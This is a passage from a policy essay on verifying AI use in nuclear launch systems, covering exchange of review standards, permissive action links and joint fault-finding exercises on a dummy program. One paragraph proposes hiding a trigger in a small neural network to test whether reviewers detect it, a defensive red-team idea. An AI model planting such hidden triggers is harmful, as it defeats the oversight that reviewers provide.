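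Rivals could not check any of this, so it makes more sense for each state to enforce rules on advice itself and for an international agreement to focus on the launch command. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that states may be unable to verify even human control of each other's weapons.

### What states could exchange without showing code

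States could start by exchanging their standards. The US Air Force already publishes its software manual, which shows that a nuclear-armed state can reveal its rules without revealing its programs. Auditors, legislators and engineers inside the country could use a published standard to show violations, although publishing it would not prove compliance.

They could also describe who appoints the reviewers, which changes require a new review and who can overrule a refusal. They would keep the tests themselves secret, as the Air Force does. Su and colleagues suggest exchanging safety practices and point to past cooperation on permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. A state gives up little by helping a rival improve these locks, and doing so makes it safer.

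Joint exercises could use a dummy launch program that neither side would ever put in a weapon. Suppose each country's reviewers examine it separately. One team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 12 faults are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%, so its own 15 are probably about 60% of the total:

15 ÷ 0.6 = 25

Together the teams found 23 different faults, which suggests that about two remain. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to miss the same kinds of fault. The organisers could also hide a trigger in a small neural network and see whether either team found it. If both failed, each government would have good reason to keep such networks away from its own launch systems, whatever the other side did. But a team might hold back its best methods, and success on a dummy program would not show that the same people had examined the real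 one.

Su and colleagues would hold these exchanges in existing forums, such as the international summits on responsible military AI, because they consider a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes a three-day meeting in Geneva in June, the first under UN auspices on military AI and international security. Kimball calls the exchanges inconclusive and favours direct talks between Washington and Moscow and between Washington and Beijing, which could produce results sooner than talks among all five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A European Leadership Network project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab aims to give negotiators in such talks a list of specific measures to choose from.
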